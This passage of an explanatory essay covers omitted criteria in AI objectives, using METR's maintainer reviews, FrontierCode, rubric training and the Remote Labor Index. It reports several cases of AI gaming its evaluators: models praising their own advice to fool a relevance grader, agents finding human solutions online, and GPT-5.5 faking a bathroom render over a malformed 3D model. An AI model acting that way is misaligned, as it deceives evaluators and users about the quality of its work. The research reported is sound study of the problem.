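In the content feed, it matters a good deal how quickly designers notice that utility is falling. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise from 2 by 0.5 a week, while diversity and well-being fall correspondingly. Utility rises from 17.6 to a peak of 20.0 after six weeks. Designers who check every four weeks would find it at 19.7 in week 4 and 19.5 in week 8, and could change the proxy after losing little utility. Designers who check once a quarter would find it at 14.1, well below its starting level.

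The second remedy can stop before reaching the best state. Suppose the system takes resources from diversity but not from well-being. Once revenue, engagement and diversity all reach 4.24, their sensitivities are equal, and a proxy that can include only two criteria can no longer guarantee an improvement. Utility is then 19.5, below the maximum of 20.

Combining the two remedies removes this limit. At each revision, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive criteria, and the system holds the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state. In the content feed, reaching that state takes two steps if the system finishes each trade before the next revision.

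| Criteria in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6.78 | 18.8 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

To choose each proxy, however, the designers must know which criteria are the most and least sensitive at that moment. So they must know all four criteria and be able to judge their values, even though the proxy can include only two. These proofs apply to criteria that people know about but can't fit into the objective. An unnamed criterion can benefit only if somebody notices the damage between revisions and names the criterion.

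Regularly revising the objective still has an advantage over never changing it. The catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' model depends on a proxy that carries no information about the system's environment beyond what the designers' true goals already provide. Designers who correct the proxy after watching the system work add some of that information, so the result doesn't show that regular revision would fail.

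People can learn more this way when they can undo what they have tried. A bad roster lasts a month, and the nurses' complaints can improve the next one. Rittel and Webber give the opposite example of a freeway, which a city can't build just to see how it works. Residents discover what the plan left out only after the road is built, so planners would do better to show them several different routes before construction starts.

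## Do AI systems pass the stated test and fail the unstated one?

AI systems that write code often pass the stated test and fail the unstated one. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that software maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. As with rosters, users care about things that are missing from the test, reward or list of criteria that developers use to train or judge the system. Someone who asks for a bug fix, for example, also wants code that colleagues can still read next year.

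### Side effects and exploited flaws

Amodei and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They argued that a designer who writes an objective for one task ignores the rest of the environment, which may be very large. The objective therefore gives no weight to anything else, including things it would be harmful to change. They called the resulting harm a negative side effect and expected it to be much more likely in complex environments.

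Much of the research that followed used simulated robots and penalised side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) surveys these methods. In one approach, the agent learns a penalty for side effects and minimises it while keeping any loss of performance on its main task within a set limit.

Language models have since begun to do paid work such as programming and design, so researchers can measure what a test leaves out by asking experts whether they would accept the result.

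*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase on its way to some dirt has still cleaned the floor, but its objective omitted the vase and needs a new criterion. A robot that pushes the dirt under a rug has cleaned nothing, and its objective needs a better measure of cleanliness. Language models also exploit flawed measures. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that learned to praise their own advice as the most relevant, which often fooled the model grading them for relevance.

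### Code that passes its tests

Coding gives the best evidence because researchers can check both the stated criterion, that the code passes the tests, and a fuller one, that a maintainer would accept the change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks that had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average, drawn from two large open-source projects. The model couldn't see the tests, and its code passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

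| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were meant to catch the fault in the first row, so the one passing attempt that had it suggests that they measured it poorly. The other four rows are criteria that the tests omitted. If the agent had traded documentation and tidiness for working code, the passing attempts should have been worse on those rows, but they were about the same. Four attempts are very few, but the results look more like neglect than a trade-off. METR estimated that each attempt would need another 26 minutes of human work, a third of the time the average task had taken a person.

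In several other attempts, the agent found the human developer's solution online. METR excluded these, so that exploit doesn't inflate the 38%.

In METR's larger 2026 study, four real maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

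The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They evidently disagree about what is good enough, so a change that meets all of one maintainer's criteria might not satisfy another. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 27 of its changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is about 40%, and the gap is 20 points instead of 33. Across the five models, the actual gap averaged 24 points with the adjustment and 35 without.

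Only part of that gap comes from omitted criteria. Maintainers could refuse a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example if it ignored the project's conventions. Only poor quality is clearly something the tests were never meant to check. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more changes that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality.

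The maintainers did not count missing tests as a fault, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. If so, some criteria are missing because people leave them out of their instructions, and people could correct that without a better model.

OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict when they were written to check one particular change but are used as a general standard. In a small check by METR, the tests rejected a valid solution to one of 27 problems.

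### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

METR's study covers no models later than 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark METR used because benchmark material had leaked into models' training data (contamination). For later models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

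*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into criteria for 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include whether a change touches only what it needs to. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails one scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A run also scores zero if the agent gained an unfair advantage from the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

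One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and for every warning in the program to go through it. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of that warning. The maintainer had made this a blocker, and a test of what the program prints today could not have caught it.

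To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author acted as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a bad solution accepted. The author also wrote a valid but unusual solution to check that the criteria weren't too rigid. A ward could use the first exercise by asking nurses to draw up the worst roster that the model would still score highly, and somebody would probably fill theirs with quick returns.

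Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models are within 8 points of one another on the old version of FrontierCode and up to 22 points apart on version 2.0. This could mean that some had learned the old criteria without learning what maintainers want more generally, especially as Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell furthest. But harder tasks may explain much of SWE-2's fall. The model solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average, and SWE-2 also fell behind on a later version of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether agents can complete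 tasks at a computer's command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on version 2.1 of that benchmark but lost by 27.3% to 57.9% on version 4.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model has since raised the best score on version 2.0 to 49.1%. These scores don't isolate failures on omitted criteria, because a zero can mean either broken code or working code that a maintainer would refuse. In Cognition's experience with Devin, models still struggle to "respect unstated constraints".

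### Training on lists of criteria

Once experts have written their criteria down, developers can also train models on them. They call such a list a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and a second language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Then

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights.

Training makes answers that score well on a rubric more likely, but qualities the rubric omits don't affect the score. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this but adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still scores 9 ÷ 9 = 1. If the rubric also gave 3 points for avoiding irrelevant detail, the same answer would score 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

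Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such criteria during training. For each question, it pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. Another language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The program merges duplicates, leaving about eight criteria, and adds these to the rubric before updating the model. This resembles showing nurses two very different rosters, except that a language model makes the comparison.

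Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in this way. It won 55.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers, against 46.4% after training on human-written rubrics alone. Drawing new criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to help. But automated judges tend to favour long answers, and correcting for length shrinks the gain over human-written rubrics from 8.6 points to 2.4. The gain was also about 2 points on new questions scored by human-written criteria.

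None of this shows that users care about the added criteria, and some may be wrong. For example, Rezaei and colleagues regret that the limewater rubric gives no credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion rewarding that remark would train the model to make a false claim.

The paper also proves a limit on how far missing criteria can distort training. It assumes that an answer's true value is a weighted sum of all the criteria, and that the rubric has the right weights for those it includes. Then

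error in a training step ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria,

where the total ignores minus signs and S measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its internal settings. Adding a true criterion always lowers this ceiling, but it can increase the error itself. Suppose the rubric lacks both a 3-point reward for detail and a 3-point penalty for length, and every detailed answer is long. The two omissions cancel out, so the training step is exactly right. If somebody adds only the reward for detail, the ceiling halves, but training now favours long answers that are no better overall.

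People's criteria also shift as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners grading a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen, much like triggered preferences. A rubric written before anyone has read an answer would lack these criteria. Early and late grades may also follow different standards, so it makes sense to regrade the first few outputs at the end.

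If people can't say how much each criterion matters, their choices between answers can narrow down the weights, as in inverse optimisation. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this with 80 evaluators. Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a person's choices. As with the manager who chose roster E, this alone doesn't show whether a criterion is missing.

The same paper has some evidence that overall verdicts rarely go against a whole list of criteria. In one collection of comparisons, among those where the listed criteria favoured the same answer however they were weighted, the overall verdict went to the other answer in only 196 of 22,437 cases (0.9%). A missing criterion is an obvious possible explanation for those 196. But the figure may be so low because people who like an answer overall tend to rate it highly on everything.

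### Do stronger models close the gap?

Evaluators can also judge a whole piece of work without a list of criteria. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

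Stronger models therefore meet many more unstated criteria than models did a year ago, since evaluators can mark work down for faults the client's brief never mentioned. One brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the Center for AI Safety still found it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

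Part of the rise to 15.8% may have come from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents up to 24 hours per project and access to over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Such a reviewer might well flag crude prongs even if the brief didn't mention them.

The remaining failures are hard to interpret because an agent may have overlooked something the client took for granted, or may have been unable to do what the brief plainly asked. To measure the gap between passing the test and producing acceptable work, researchers need both a stated test and a fuller judgement of the same work. METR had both, and found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points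 a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could have been growing or shrinking.

Newer models can also widen the gap between an automated judge and a human one. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, which had a pass rate of about 3%. The judge then passed far too many projects by newer models: 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3% by human judges, and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for choosing between them, but using its verdicts to train a model would be risky.

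Lists of criteria miss things even when the newest models do the work. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Anthropic's page gives both a rubric score and an Elo rating, which is usually calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric score, at 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus's work about three times in four. Judges seem to value something that the rubric omits or underweights, which could be anything from sound judgement to attractive formatting.

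All these measures depend on a judge who recognises the unstated criterion. Many jewellers would notice crude prongs, and a stronger model can learn to avoid them from jewellers' work. But neither the evaluator nor the model can know that this client wanted the ring to resemble her grandmother's. A high score on the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't show that a model can meet such personal preferences. To discover them, an agent would have to ask the client, or show her a sketch before finishing the ring.
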